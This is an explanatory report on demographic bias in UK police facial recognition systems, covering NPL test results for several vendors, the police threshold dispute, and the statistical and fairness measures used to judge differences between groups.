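NPL gave no estimate for the real database, which has 19 million photos, about 100 times as many as NPL's test database. Unlike the test database, the real one does not have equal numbers of each group. In the 2020 to 2022 arrest figures that NPL used, Black women accounted for 1% of arrests and white women for 13%. If the real database has the same proportions, it holds about 190,000 photos of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 2.5 million of white women, 84 times as many.

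If false candidates always come from the searched person's own group and Cognitec's software follows the formula, the FPIR at a threshold of 0.80 would be about 49% for Black women and 8% for white women. The ratio between them would fall from 100 to six, but both groups would get far more false candidates than in the test. The figure for white women is especially uncertain because it depends on that single volunteer.

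NPL also asked who would appear among the false candidates if police searched for each demographic group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be the top false candidate in 9% of the searches that returned a false candidate, although they would be the subject of 1% of all searches. White men would be the top false candidate in 29% of the searches that returned one, although they would be the subject of 69% of all searches.

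The demographics of the people police search for also affect who appears as a false candidate. Black men would be 5% of the top false candidates if those demographics matched the census, and 16% if they matched arrests. NPL notes that this effect can be larger than that of the algorithm's own bias. But the two effects multiply, so a biased algorithm is a greater concern for a force that searches for Black suspects more often.

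### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, describes how police leaders responded to NPL's review. The leaders learned from it in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

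The council acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The council and the Home Office refused to say what threshold police now use, but the Home Office's summary puts the chance of finding a listed person at over 99% at the operational setting. If that figure comes from NPL's test, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower, where false candidates were common and unevenly spread across groups. The Home Office's statement that the software is biased only "in a limited set of circumstances" is hard to accept, since those circumstances appear to include normal use.

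The police argue that a search only produces leads, and that losing them leaves dangerous people free. DESIblitz, a British South Asian news site, quotes the council's lead for the database as saying that police reverted to the old threshold to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm". The council also reissued training and guidance, and said it was confident that existing safeguards protected people from the bias. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

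Critics reply that the police knowingly restored a bias for convenience. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He added that wrong matches waste police time. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, called the bias "concerning". Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match, so the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

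The fall from 56% to 14% cannot settle this dispute, because it includes both wrong and right candidates. On NPL's photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed over nine in ten false positives and lost fewer than 2% of listed people. Raising it to 0.90 lost about 7%. If the same were true of police pictures, nearly all the lost leads would have been false. But a blurred picture of the right person also gets a lower score, so the higher threshold probably removed more correct matches than NPL's figures suggest. The case for reversal is incomplete without a measurement of this loss, which the police could have made by repeating searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often the culprit disappeared from the results.

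It also depends on human checks working. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence rather than evidence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

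### The replacement

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the software the Home Office has bought to replace Cognitec's. NPL used the same volunteers, photos and custody archive, so the results are directly comparable.

Idemia's algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score it gave to a correct match was 3,981, and the highest it gave to a false one was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores therefore produced no errors for any group.

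Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the FPIR was 5% overall, but 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men, 3.2% for white women and 3.8% for white men. NPL judged only the age differences to be statistically significant at this setting. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 95% of listed people overall, but 90.2% of Black women, 95.3% of Black men and 98.3% of Asian men.

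A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office was more accurate in its written summary, where it said only that police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups.

The error-free range would probably shrink in a much larger database. In NPL's test, raising the threshold by about 480 points reduced the FPIR tenfold, from 10% to 1%. If that trend continued and the formula held, a threshold of 3,500 would produce a false candidate in about 0.4% of searches of 19 million similar photos. That would be far better than Cognitec's result on NPL's small database at a threshold of 0.80. Poor pictures could also narrow the range from the top, because they would lower the scores of correct matches.

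Comparing vendors is fairer at settings where each makes a similar number of errors. The table includes Corsight's live-camera software, which NPL tested on video of the same volunteers. All figures are FPIRs for searches against about 180,000 photos.

| Group | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 | Corsight at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
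| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| White men | 0% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Black women had the highest error rate with all three products, but Idemia's errors were spread much more evenly across groups than the others'. Idemia's algorithm avoided most of Cognitec's disparity on the same photos, so most of that disparity is not inherent in face recognition.

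### Live cameras: NEC and Corsight

A live system has to find faces in moving video, where people may look away or disappear behind someone else. Mansfield tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces were using in 2022. His 405 volunteers walked past police cameras among the crowds on Oxford Street, at Piccadilly Circus and in Cardiff. The operational watchlists did not include the volunteers, so a test alert could not interrupt the policing. NPL later replayed the video against its own watchlist of 178,000 custody photos, about 20 times as many as police had used in any live operation.

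| NEC threshold | Listed people recognised | FPIR | Black, Asian and white volunteers falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 22, 8 and 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 11, 4 and 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 4, 2 and 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1, 0 and 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0, 0 and 0 |

Black volunteers made 29% of the passages but were two-thirds of the people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56. Mansfield judged the difference statistically significant at the two lowest thresholds but not at 0.60 or 0.62, where there were few false matches to compare. He recommended that police use a threshold of 0.60 or above where they could.

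Some differences had little to do with the matching algorithm. At a threshold of 0.60, after staff adjusted the software that finds faces in the video, the system recognised 84% of people under 21 and 93% of those over 42. Most of the under-21s were police cadets who came on the busiest day, when the system recognised 77% of people under 170 centimetres tall and 91% of taller people. Shorter people are easier to lose behind others in a crowd, so moving the camera might help them more than changing the algorithm.

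In its 2026 test of Corsight Apollo 4, NPL replayed the same video with a watchlist of 180,000. At a threshold of 55, Corsight recognised 89% of listed people, the same share as NEC at a threshold of 0.60 with the adjusted face-finding settings. Corsight's FPIR was 0.17% and NEC's was 0.30%, so Corsight was somewhat more accurate on this video.

At 55, Corsight recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men. The difference was not statistically significant, and filming conditions caused part of it. More Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly Circus day, when the system recognised 93% of all listed people, compared with 84% on the worst day, at Oxford Street.

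### Why "no bias" applies to one setting only

Any algorithm can look unbiased if its FPIR is measured at an extreme threshold. If the threshold is high enough, every group has an FPIR of zero, and with no threshold every group has an FPIR of 100%. The software may still give higher scores to photos of two different Black women than to photos of two different white men, but this does not affect the FPIR at either extreme. Similarly, TPIR can be nearly 100% for every group at a low threshold but unequal at a high one.

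In the NEC test, the software ranked the right person first in every search without a threshold, so its success at finding people did not vary by demographic group. False candidates did vary by group. The false matches that Mansfield examined in the still photos, those scoring at least 0.56, involved 11 Black, four Asian and two white volunteers. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), a police summary of the test, stated that there was no demographic variation in retrospective search, which was true only of finding the right person.

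The size of the watchlist can also change whether the software is judged equitable. NPL used its Corsight results to estimate the FPIR for watchlists closer in size to those the police use. It called the software equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups was too small to matter in practice. For false alerts, it checked whether the FPIR for the worst-affected group was within the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Black women were the worst-affected group at every threshold in the table.

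| Corsight threshold | 180,000 faces | 18,000 faces | 1,800 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.67% | 0.27%, not equitable | 0.03%, equitable |
| 45 | 5.02% | 0.50%, not equitable | 0.05%, equitable |
| 40 | 10.24% | 1.02%, not equitable | 0.10%, not equitable |

NPL judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 for both of the smaller watchlists. With 18,000 faces, the estimated FPIR for Black women was 0.08%, slightly below the limit, and there were too few false alerts to reveal a difference between groups. If a force lowered the threshold to 50 to catch more wanted people, NPL's judgment would still apply to a watchlist of 1,800 faces but not to one of 18,000.

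Science & Technology in Policing's summary of this test, *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, mentions that NPL considered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50. It reports no significant differences at 63 and 55 but omits the result at 50.

Error rates depend on a system's image quality requirements as well as its threshold. When Mansfield's team kept the threshold at 0.60 but relaxed NEC's requirements for how clear and how frontal a face had to be, the system recognised 89% of people on the watchlist instead of 85%. It also compared more poor images with the watchlist, and false alerts rose from ten to twelve.

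## Judging whether a difference between groups is real and how large it is

A difference between two groups' error rates may come from the software or from who happened to be tested. In NIST's age-check results, an algorithm that Idemia submitted in June 2025 admitted 3% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa and none of those born in Eastern Europe. To interpret that difference, a reader needs to know how much each rate could have varied by chance and whether three percentage points is a large gap.

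### Intervals around small rates

Suppose an age check wrongly admits two of 200 minors, a rate of 1%. Another 200 minors might have produced no errors, or five. Testers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range that will contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests. The textbook formula, for a measured rate p and n people, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here it gives −0.4% to 2.4%, and an error rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval copes better with rare errors:

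[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The interval around the measured rate of 1% runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, so the true rate could be more than three times the measured one. With 20 errors among 2,000 minors, the measured rate is still 1%, but the interval narrows to 0.6% to 1.5%.

The textbook formula for the margin of error fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Hanaoka and colleagues report Idemia's rate for East European boys as "0.000 ± 0.000", which would mean that the software never admits one. If the true rate is p, the chance that n people produce no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who finds no errors can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If NIST had photos of 400 such boys, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. Showing that a rate is below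 0.1% takes about 3,000 people with no errors.

### Repeated attempts and shared faces

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent. In NPL's test of Corsight, none of the 168 white volunteers set off a false alert at a threshold of 50, and most walked past the camera ten times. If their roughly 1,700 passages were independent, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below about 0.2%. But software that wrongly matches a person to someone on the watchlist may well do so again the next time that person walks past. If it gave the same result every time a person passed, the test would contain only 168 independent results, and the upper limit would be 1.8%.

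Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups*, give a formula for the cases in between. If n people make m attempts each, the variance of the measured error rate e is:

Variance = e(1 − e)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The correlation ρ is 0 if a person's attempts are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. A test of n people making m attempts each gives as much information as nm ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent attempts. Schuckers and colleagues used values of ρ from 0.05 to 0.45 in their simulations to cover earlier estimates. If 200 people make ten attempts each, their 2,000 attempts are equivalent to about 1,380 independent attempts when ρ is 0.05 and about 400 when it is 0.45. Extra attempts per person soon add little, because even unlimited attempts by 200 people can't give more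 information than 200/ρ independent attempts, which is 444 when ρ is 0.45.

Pairs of different people also overlap. A tester can make 499,500 pairs from photos of 1,000 people, but each person appears in 999 of them, so one face that resembles many others can cause a large share of the false matches. The 195 billion pairs in NIST's 2019 study therefore contain far less information than 195 billion independent pairs would.

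A tester can allow for both problems by bootstrapping. The computer draws people at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as took part. It recalculates the error rate using all the results from each person drawn, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval. Drawing individual photos or pairs instead of people would make the interval too narrow.

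### How many people a test needs

Before recruiting anyone, a tester should decide what size of difference the test has to detect. The usual formula for the number of people per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the true rates are 1% and 2%, each group needs 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 independent people. If they are 0.1% and 0.2%, each group needs about 23,500.

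Government archives can supply such numbers, but staged trials rarely can. If each volunteer makes ten attempts and ρ is 0.3, a tester still needs about 860 people per group to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one. NPL's trial had 111 Black and 98 Asian volunteers. Trials of that size can reveal large disparities, as NPL's did, but will usually miss a doubling of a small error rate.

Part 10 of the international standard *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2024), which covers differences between demographic groups, requires testers to write a plan before testing begins. The plan must state the groups, the size of difference that matters, the target sample size and the acceptable risks of a false finding and of a missed one. The standard also advises testers to record people's demographic groups separately instead of guessing them from the photos. A distorting lens, for example,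 could change both the guess and the match score, making group and score seem linked when they are not. The standard covers recognition, but this advice also suits age estimation.

### "No significant difference" is not equality

Suppose a tester finds three errors among 300 people in one group and seven among 300 in another. The rates are 1.0% and 2.3%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a difference of three points, so the second group's true rate could be several times the first's. With 300 people per group, a test has about a 17% chance of detecting a true difference between 1% and 2%. A vendor could therefore pass most such tests by using small samples.

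When a rule flags only differences too large for chance to explain, a significant result is informative, but a non-significant one may only mean that the sample was small. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), which researchers carried out with the US General Services Administration, uses such a rule to decide whether a product is inequitable. NPL's favourable judgment of Corsight at a threshold of 55 has the same limitation because it rests on only seven false alerts.

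Checking whether two groups' confidence intervals overlap is no better. Schuckers and colleagues note that NIST's 2019 study plotted an interval for each group but gave no rule for deciding when an algorithm was fair, and they warn against using overlap as one. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have error rates of 3% and 5%. Their intervals, 2.1% to 4.3% and 3.8% to 6.5%, overlap, but the difference is significant because its own interval, 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points, excludes zero.

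An equivalence test is more useful because it checks whether the difference is small enough to accept. The tester first sets a margin, say one percentage point, and then calculates a 90% interval for the difference. This gives the same result as two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. The groups count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1. In the example with 300 people per group, the interval is −0.4 to 3.1, so the software does not pass. If a test of 3,000 people per group found rates of 2.0% and 2.2%, the interval would be −0.4 to 0.8, and the software would pass.

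A vendor then gains nothing from a small test, because a small sample gives a wide interval. But even fair software needs a large test. If both true rates are 2%, the test needs about 3,400 people per group for an 80% chance of passing with a one-point margin. The tester must also set the margin before seeing the results, since afterwards it is easy to choose one that the software meets. ISO/IEC do not specify an acceptable difference and leave that to regulators and buyers.

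### Chance findings among many groups

NIST's face-matching results cover 50 groups. Suppose an algorithm had the same true error rate for all of them, and a tester compared each group with the overall rate, accepting a 5% risk of a false finding each time. On average, two or three groups would look different by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

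The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 50 groups the tester reports a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.1% of the time. This limits the risk of any false finding to 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect. Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate with 80% power takes about 5,000 people per group instead of 2,300. Testers need fewer people if they use the first test to find groups that may differ and then retest any such group on new people, which requires only one comparison.

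Schuckers and colleagues propose a single margin of error for all groups, intended for readers without statistical training. They use bootstrapping to estimate how far the most extreme group's rate would be from the overall rate if all the true rates were equal. In their illustration, the overall false non-match rate is 10% and the margin is three points, so any group below 7% or above 13% counts as different. Three of the 20 groups fall outside that range.

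Chance also exaggerates the gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose each of 50 groups has 400 people and a true error rate of 2%. The best group will typically have about three errors and the worst about 15. A report giving only the ratio of worst to best would show a fivefold disparity even though the groups' true error rates are equal.

### Ways to summarise a disparity

Once a difference seems real, the auditor has to describe its size. With two groups this usually means subtracting one error rate from the other or dividing one by the other. With K groups whose rates are e₁ to e_K, and whose average is ē, the common measures are:

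Difference = highest rate − lowest rate

Ratio, worst to best = highest rate ÷ lowest rate

Worst to geometric mean = highest rate ÷ (e₁ × e₂ × … × e_K)^(1/K)

Gini index = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| ÷ [2K(K − 1)ē]

ISO/IEC include differences and ratios for comparing two groups, and the last two measures for comparing more than two. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when every group has the same error rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors.

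The difference between groups' error rates is the easiest measure to interpret, but it is bound to be small when all the rates are small, as with false match rates. Ratios, however, can be very large when the rates are tiny. In health statistics, relative measures of inequality also tend to be larger when the overall level of an indicator is low, according to the World Health Organization's guide *Interpreting summary measures of health inequality*.

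A ratio is also undefined when the best group has no errors. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) point out in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* that the geometric mean draws on every group, so one unusually low rate affects it less. But a single zero still makes the geometric mean zero, which Vemury and Howard (2022) listed as an unresolved problem in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, their slides on the draft ISO/IEC standard. Replacing zeros with a small number does not really solve it, because the result depends on the number chosen. Idemia's algorithm admitted no 17-year-old boys born in two of NIST's six regions. If an auditor replaces both zeros with 0.1%, the worst rate is 7 times the geometric mean, but with 0.01% it is 16 times.

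The ratio of the worst error rate to the geometric mean also depends on the number of groups. If one group's error rate is 100 times every other group's, the ratio is 10 with two groups and 91 with 50. Reports that divide people into different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable on this measure.

### The Gini index on six regions

Hanaoka and colleagues use the Gini index to summarise how an age check's false positive rate varies by region of birth. The table shows three algorithms' rates for 17-year-old boys at a challenge age of 25, from the region with the lowest rate to the region with the highest.

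| | Idemia (June 2025) | Cyberlink (July 2025) | Hangzhuo AIlu (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six regional rates | 0%, 0%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.6%, 3% | 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 34%, 44%, 53%, 55%, 67%, 68% |
| Difference | 3 points | 3 points | 34 points |
| Worst to best | No value | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Worst to geometric mean | No value | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gini index | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Six regions make 15 pairs. For Idemia, the differences within those pairs add up to 17 percentage points, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to 34. The average rate is 0.767%, so the denominator is 2 × 6 × 5 × 0.767, or 46. The index is therefore 34 ÷ 46, or 0.74, slightly below NIST's 0.75 because the printed rates are rounded. For Hangzhuo AIlu, the differences add up to 241 points and the average rate is 53.5%, so the index is 482 ÷ 3,210, or 0.15.

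Idemia's algorithm admits no more than 3% of the boys from any region, while Hangzhuo AIlu's admits at least a third from every region. Idemia's therefore protects every group better, but Hangzhuo AIlu's is much fairer by the measure in NIST's table, where lower values are better.

Idemia's score is also imprecise. NIST reports a margin of two percentage points on the 3% rate for West African boys. If the other rates stayed the same, the index would be 0.54 with a true rate of 1% and 0.82 with a true rate of 5%.

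Öztürk and colleagues found the same problem in face matching. They asked nine AI models that accept images, eight of them general-purpose and one specialised for faces, to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that two photos showed the same person. They then set each model's threshold so that its false match and false non-match rates were equal. On one set of photos, the specialised model was the most accurate, with an error rate of 5.1% and a Gini index of 0.092 across four ethnic groups. A general-purpose model with an error rate of 33.7% scored better, at 0.059. (Their formula omits a correction for small numbers of groups, so these values are not comparable with NIST's.)

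An auditor can also lower the index by merging groups. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, which have an index of 0.25. Combining the first two leaves two groups with 10 errors each and an index of zero. The paper recommends that anyone reporting the index also state the groups and their sizes. Even then, the index does not identify the worst-affected group, since swapping two groups' rates leaves it unchanged.

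### Putting both kinds of error into one number

Some researchers have tried to combine false matches and false non-matches in a single score. The Swiss institute Idiap proposed the fairness discrepancy rate, which takes the largest difference between groups in each error rate, adds the two with weights, and subtracts the total from 1. NIST scientists proposed the inequity rate, which raises the worst-to-best ratio for each error to a power that reflects that error's importance, then multiplies the two results. Howard and colleagues tested both measures on NIST's 2019 results for 126 algorithms.

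More than 95% of the algorithms scored between 0.9 and 1 on Idiap's measure when the weights were equal. False match rates are so small that differences in them hardly affected the result until their weight reached 99%. NIST's measure avoided this, but it has no upper limit and is undefined when a group has no errors. Howard and colleagues proposed a weighted average of two Gini indices, which solves those problems but still doesn't reflect the overall level of error. They acknowledge that software could score perfectly by rejecting every pair of photos, and advise buyers to compare fairness and accuracy together. The published standard covers combined scores only in an informative annex.

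In report 8429, its 2022 draft on summarising demographic differences, NIST also found no measure perfectly suited to expressing its results, according to Biometric Update. One difficulty was that a measure could rank an algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for another below an algorithm that is less accurate for both. NIST's leading candidate, the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean of the groups' rates, does not remove this difficulty. Rates of 0.001% and 0.1% give a ratio of 10, while rates of 1% and 2% give 1.4.

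No formula that measures only relative inequality can avoid this, so an auditor should always print an index beside the rates it summarises. NIST's current table for face matching gives each algorithm's best and worst group rates before five summary measures, so a buyer can see whether a large ratio comes from one very low rate or one very high one. But the table has no column for uncertainty and does not show how many errors the best group's rate is based on.

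## Converting error rates into numbers of people harmed

An error rate of 1% could mean that one employee a week waits at an office door, or that guards confront thousands of innocent shoppers. To estimate the harm to a group, an auditor needs to know how many of its members reach the gate, what share of them the gate should stop (the base rate), how often the gate makes each kind of mistake, and what each mistake costs. The expected harm is:

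Harm = n × [(1 − p) × b × C₁ + p × a × C₂]

Here n is the group's number of visits, p is its base rate, b is its false-block rate, and a is its false-pass rate. C₁ and C₂ are the harms done by one false block and one false pass. NIST's ineffectiveness and inconvenience measures for age checks account for who is likely to try the gate, but not for how much harm an error does.

### Precision at a watchlist

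Suppose two groups each make 100,000 visits to a shopping street where police run a live camera. One visitor in 10,000 is on the watchlist, so each group includes ten listed visitors, and the software recognises nine of the ten in each group. It also raises a false alert for 0.01% of the unlisted visitors in group A and 0.1% of those in group B.

Group A sets off nine correct alerts and about ten false ones. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 9 ÷ 19, or 47%. Group B sets off nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so its precision is 8%. An officer who approaches someone from group B after an alert will have the wrong person 11 times out of 12, even though the software raises no alert for about 99.9% of that group's unlisted visitors. Precision is low because unlisted visitors outnumber listed ones by almost 10,000 to one.

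The next table keeps the error rates fixed and changes only each group's share of the 200,000 visits.

| Visits by A and B | False alerts, A | False alerts, B | Correct alerts, both groups | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 18 | 14% |
| 180,000 and 20,000 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 32% |
| 20,000 and 180,000 | 2 | 180 | 18 | 9% |

Precision within each group is the same in every row, and so is an innocent visitor's risk on each visit. But moving the camera from the first street to the second would more than double the overall precision without improving the software. On the second street, group B accounts for 10% of the visits but more than half of the false alerts.

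Risk also builds up for people who pass often. If visits were independent, an unlisted resident who walked down the street 200 times a year would have an 18% chance of at least one false alert in group B and a 2% chance in group A. In practice, false matches cluster, so a few residents who resemble someone on the list would probably set off alerts repeatedly.

### The base rate at an age check

An age check with a 5% false-pass rate and a 12% false-block rate looks very different on two websites that each run 100,000 checks.

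| | 5% of visitors are minors | 40% of visitors are minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors admitted | 250 | 2,000 |
| Adults admitted | 83,600 | 52,800 |
| Minors as a share of those admitted | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Minors stopped | 4,750 | 38,000 |
| Adults stopped | 11,400 | 7,200 |
| Adults as a share of those stopped | 71% | 16% |

The first site could advertise that 99.7% of the people it admits are adults, but the figure would be 95% with no age check at all. A minor who tries either site has the same 1 in 20 chance of getting in.

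The check is easier to justify on the second site, where it stops about five minors for every adult, whereas on the first it stops more than two adults for every minor. An operator therefore needs to estimate how many minors visit before deciding whether the check is justified, and cannot get that estimate from the system's own records.

### Why groups with different base rates cannot be equal in every way

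Two groups can also have different base rates at the same gate. An auditor might then want them to have equal false positive rates, equal true positive rates and equal precision. Except in special cases, this is impossible. In what follows, a positive is an alert, f is the false positive rate and t is the true positive rate. Out of n visits, there are npt correct alerts and n(1 − p)f false ones, so:

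Precision = pt ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f]

Dividing the correct alerts by the false ones gives a simpler relation:

Precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (t ÷ f)

If two groups have the same t and f, the last factor is the same for both, so their precision can be equal only if p is equal too. The exceptions are software that makes no false alerts, whose precision is 100% for everyone, and software that makes no correct ones.

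Suppose the software recognises 90% of listed visitors and has a false-alert rate of 0.01% in both groups. If 1 in 1,000 visitors from one group and 1 in 10,000 from the other are on the list, precision is 90% for the first and 47% for the second. Raising the first group's false-alert rate to 0.1% would satisfy an auditor who insisted on equal precision. Innocent people in that group would then be ten times as likely as other innocent people to set off an alert, merely because the police are looking for more people who share their ethnicity or sex.

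Chouldechova (2017) proved the result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, in response to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that people rated high-risk reoffended about equally often in both groups. Both findings were correct. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with the same precision and true positive rate for both groups must have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

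*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about systems that output a probability. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 30% turn out to be positive. The second is that the average score of people who are positive, y, is the same in both groups. The third is that the average score of people who are not, x, is also the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, this equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. The paper also shows that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only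 if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Operators therefore have to choose which measure to equalize across groups. For people passing a watchlist camera, equal false-alert rates matter most, since an innocent person's risk of a police stop should not depend on how many similar-looking people are on the list. Precision matters to the officer deciding how far to trust an alert. Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning about calibration suggests that if precision differs between groups, the officer has an incentive to treat the same alert differently depending on the person's group. Requiring more evidence before any stop seems a better way to address this than wrongly flagging more people in one group.

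At an age check, equal false-pass rates among minors of the same age protect children in every group equally, and equal false-block rates among adults of the same age distribute document checks fairly. Operators have little reason to equalise the share of minors among the people admitted, because nobody uses that figure to decide how to treat an individual. At a document gate, the operator cannot calculate precision because nobody knows how many travellers are impostors. Equal false match rates protect document holders in every group equally from impersonation, and equal false non-match rates prevent some groups from waiting longer than others.

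A vendor cannot use the theorem to excuse unequal false positive rates, because the theorem still allows an operator to equalise both error rates and accept that precision will differ between groups. It also doesn't explain why three products tested by the National Physical Laboratory returned false candidates most often for Black women, since the laboratory measured those rates only on people who were not in the database. Base rates also need scrutiny, because the share of a group that is on a watchlist depends partly on whom the police choose to put there.

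### London's live cameras

The Metropolitan Police's cameras have had much higher precision than the software in the example above. In 2024–25, 99.5% of their 2,077 alerts were correct. Their false-alert rate was 0.0003% of faces scanned, about one-thirtieth of group A's. Listed people were also more common, since about one face in 1,500 set off a correct alert. According to SE Londoner, a local news site, false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, though the force used the cameras only three times in 2020.

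The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, London, with one false alert. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives the number of arrests as 173. If each arrest followed a correct alert, precision was above 99%.

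The British Transport Police tried the same kind of technology at railway stations. By June 2026, the force had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). In September, Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reported that the total had passed 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

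The false-alert rates in Croydon and at the stations were both about 1 in 500,000, and one error in each place is too few to tell whether the rates differ. Yet almost every alert in Croydon was right, and the only one at the stations by June was wrong. The most likely reason is a lower base rate at the stations. Transport for London said that the rail watchlist was limited to people linked to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. The transport police said they had deliberately set a high bar for whom to look for, according to EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*. The cameras may also have missed some passengers on the watchlist, who would not appear in a count of alerts.

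Precision here measures only whether the software identified people correctly. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests, so over half of the people correctly recognised were not arrested. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the cameras, counted 925 people whom officers stopped in 2025 without taking further action (*The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, 2026). The Metropolitan Police reported only 12 false alerts that year (*Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*), so nearly all of the 925 must have been correctly identified. Some watchlists include people subject to court orders, for example, and an officer may stop and question one of them in the street, only to find that he is obeying his order.

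### Eight out of ten

Eight of the ten people the cameras wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black, the BBC reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police said this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch called the figure "disturbing", and Garbett argues that it shows the burden of proving one's identity falls unevenly on Londoners.

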